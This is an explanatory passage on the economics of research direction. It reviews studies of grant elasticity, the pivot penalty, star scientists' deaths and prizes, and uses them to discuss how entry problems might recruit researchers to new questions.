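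To measure how far a request lay from someone's earlier work, Myers used the algorithm with which PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, suggests related articles. It scores the similarity of two documents *a* and *b* by adding up the topics they share:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ(*a*) · *λ*ⱼ(*b*) / *f*ⱼ

Here *λ*ⱼ(*a*) rises with how often document *a* uses topic *j*, and *f*ⱼ is how common the topic is across all documents. If *λ* is 1 in both documents, a shared topic that appears in one document in 100 adds 100 to the score, while one that appears in one in 10,000 adds 10,000. Two papers that discuss the Zika virus therefore count as much closer than two that discuss vaccines.

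Myers illustrates the scale with a team that has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys, and uses three existing papers as examples of what the team might do next.

| Possible next project | Similarity to the Zika trial |
| --- | --- |
| Test a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys | One standard deviation above the average next project |
| Test a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in rhesus monkeys | About average |
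| Develop a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses | One standard deviation below average |

He estimated that scientists would need about four times as much expected grant money to choose the second project over the first. *The elasticity of science* (2018), a Marginal Revolution blog post that reproduces the abstract of his working paper, puts the increase at $1 million a year. But both projects test a viral vaccine in the same species of monkey, so an outsider would hardly call switching between them a change of direction.

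The estimate comes from comparing how topic and money affect a scientist's chance of applying. In one version of Myers's model, a request that is one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raises that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raises it by 4.1 in 10,000. A larger sum also attracts rivals, which discourages other scientists from applying. Myers couldn't observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so he estimated the number by adding up everyone's predicted chance of applying. If he had ignored rivals, the effect of money would have looked little more than half as large.

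According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists most similar to a request has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity. A funder who announces a new topic will therefore hear mainly from people already working on something close to it.

Myers gives several reasons why changing topics is so expensive: a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, specialised knowledge is less valuable in other areas, and scientists have preferences about what they study. Machine-learning researchers seldom need new laboratory equipment to change topics, so they may be cheaper to redirect, but the other two reasons also apply to them.

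The study's main weakness is that NIH doesn't choose its requests at random. Staff told Myers that they use them to fill gaps in their portfolio, which are often topics that scientists had avoided. If the largest sums go to the least popular topics, the study will underestimate how much money influences scientists' choice of topic. Congress also influences NIH's choice and may favour diseases with good scientific prospects, which would lead to an overestimate.

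Targeted grants may still be good value. Myers found that they seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But this doesn't mean they bring in scientists from distant fields.

### The pivot penalty

Scientists who do move tend to have less success with the new work. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from what their authors had done before. For papers, they compared the journals in the reference lists. If *u* records how often a researcher's earlier papers cited each journal, and *v* does the same for the new paper, then

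pivot = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. A researcher who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has a pivot of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

Hill and colleagues also found that the share of papers among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year fell steeply as pivots grew larger. They found the same pattern in nearly every field, among beginners and established researchers, and in patents. It has become stronger over the past five decades.

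This doesn't prove that moving causes the loss, because people may change topic when their earlier work is going badly. To address this, Hill and colleagues looked at shocks that researchers had not chosen, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew scientists from many fields to one subject. Papers on COVID-19 attracted a great deal of attention, but authors whose earlier work was far from the subject did worse than those whose work was already close to it.

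The pandemic was sudden, but scientists still chose whether to write about it, and those who came from distant fields may have been less careful. Citations also reflect both a paper's quality and its reception, so a newcomer unknown in the field may receive fewer citations for equally good work. For someone deciding whether to move, though, the prospect of doing weaker work and the prospect of a poorer reception are about equally discouraging.

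AI tools may be giving researchers another reason to stay with familiar topics. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on why scientists play safe, describes a study of 41 million papers that James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues published in January 2026. Authors who used AI published more than three times as many articles as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Part of the difference in output may be because productive researchers took up AI sooner.

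### Leading scientists as a barrier

The people who already lead a field also affect newcomers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to small biomedical fields when a leading scientist died. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they selected 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. These scientists died at a median age of 61 and had, on average, received $16.6 million in NIH grants and written 138 papers.

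"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" used PubMed's algorithm to find papers similar to those each scientist published in the last five years of life, and treated the resulting groups of papers as the scientist's subfields. It then matched each subfield with a similar one whose leader had survived. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the subfield that lost its leader minus the change in the matched one. For example, if outsiders' papers rise from 100 to 115 a year in the first and from 100 to 106 in the second, the estimated effect is nine extra papers a year.

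Former collaborators published less in the field after the scientist's death. The number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent on average, according to the 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues. The new work came mostly from people who had not been active in the field, although the researchers had expected the dead scientist's rivals to take over. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

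That last finding doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because the two studies compare different things. Hill and colleagues compared large moves with small ones across all of research. Azoulay and colleagues looked at outsiders who had waited for an opening, and probably only those with something valuable to offer published.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had used their influence over grants and journals to keep outsiders out of their fields. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge someone so eminent, since most of the new entry after a star's death was in fields that had lost an especially accomplished leader. A star's former collaborators could still hold outsiders back after the death, particularly in close-knit fields or where the collaborators had a say over funding and publication.

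Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, where research groups are organised differently. They also report averages for fields, so their results don't show what any particular entrant went on to do.

If eminence alone deters outsiders, an entry problem should attract more of them when nobody dominates it, as was the case with phage research when Delbrück took it up. The same effect could hinder recruiters who are the leading figures on the target question, since newcomers may hesitate to contradict them. The outsiders in this study brought different ideas with them, so recruiters who attract such people should expect them to change the question.

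### Prizes and growth

Prizes also seem to draw people to a topic. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) followed more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. It examined ordinary scientific prizes, which honour past work, rather than inducement prizes such as DARPA's. Times Higher Education's *Research areas that win science prizes ‘see 40 per cent growth’* reports that the study covered over 400 prizes, awarded almost 3,000 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin and colleagues linked each prize to the topics in which the winner had made meaningful contributions, then compared those topics with others that had similar past growth, standing in their discipline and mix of researchers.

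In the five to ten years after the prize, Jin and colleagues found these differences between prizewinning topics and their matches:

| Measure | Prizewinning topics |
| --- | --- |
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Scientists who stayed | 55% more |
| New entrants | 37% more |
| Star scientists who joined | 47% more |

Funding did not explain the growth. Topics grew more when the prize came with money, was specific to one discipline or honoured recent work.

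A prize could cause such growth by showing scientists that work on a topic earns respect. But prize committees also try to pick topics that are likely to grow, and their members hear about promising results before publication. Matching topics on past growth can't account for this knowledge. Suppose two topics have each grown by 5 per cent a year, and specialists award a prize to the first because they know that a laboratory working on it has just made its main experiment ten times cheaper. The first topic would have grown faster even without the prize, but a researcher comparing the two would attribute the difference to the prize.

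An earlier version of the study, *Prizes Signal Scientific Revolutions* (Jin, 2020), treats a prize as a possible signal of coming growth, which is safer than treating it as the cause. It reports that the extraordinary growth begins in the year after the prize. Prizes could cause this growth, or committees could be good at spotting topics that are about to take off. Either could also explain the larger effect for recent work. Comparing prizewinning topics with those that narrowly missed a prize would help distinguish the two explanations, since the committee would have thought almost as highly of the topics that missed.

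### What an entry problem can change

These studies suggest that an entry problem could help a recruiter by reducing how far researchers have to move from their current work, lowering the penalty for changing topics, or giving them credit that makes up for that penalty.

Myers's result gives a rough idea of how much more money it takes to move researchers further from their current work. Suppose the target question is two standard deviations further from a researcher's work than the project they would otherwise choose. If each standard deviation takes four times the money, going straight to the target takes 16 times as much. An entry problem halfway there takes only four times as much, but someone must still fund another fourfold increase for the second step. Myers estimated the cost of a small change, so applying the estimate twice is a guess.

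The entry problem also has to draw on some of the same journals as the target question. Suppose the researcher who cites journals A and B wants to move to a target question that draws on C and D. The pivot is then 1, the maximum. If they first write as many papers on an entry problem that draws on B and C as they had written before, their record contains A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:1, and the pivot to the target question falls to about 0.71. It approaches 0.5 as they write more papers on the entry problem. But if the entry problem draws on B and an unrelated journal E, the pivot stays at 1 however many papers they write.

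A clear score might lower the penalty, because it lets readers see that a newcomer's method works even if they don't know the newcomer. For example, anyone could see that Stanford's car had finished first in the desert. None of the four studies tested this, and a score could reduce only the part of the penalty that comes from how people receive a newcomer's work.

The 37 per cent rise in entrants is probably close to the most that a typical prize achieves, since some of that growth would have happened anyway. Myers found a much larger, hundredfold difference between the closest one per cent of scientists and those at the 80th percentile. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the first counts authors and the second describes the chance of applying for a grant, and few scientists can be in the closest one per cent. Still, recruiters will probably gain more by choosing a problem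 close to what many researchers already do than by offering a prize for a distant one. But such a problem usually leaves researchers with most of the distance to the target question still to cover.

None of the four studies measures carry-over. Myers observed who applied for a grant on a requested topic, but not where the work led. Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists moved, but not whether the move led to a harder question. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers entering a field. Jin and colleagues did measure whether scientists stayed, but that result could be bad for a recruiter, because a prize for work on the entry problem may keep people working on that problem.

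Researchers could use the same tools to study carry-over by calculating each recruit's distance from the target question every year and comparing it with that of similar scientists who never took up the entry problem. They would need another way to measure difficulty. The PubMed algorithm compares topics and Hill and colleagues compared reference lists, but an easy paper can have the same topic and references as a very hard one.
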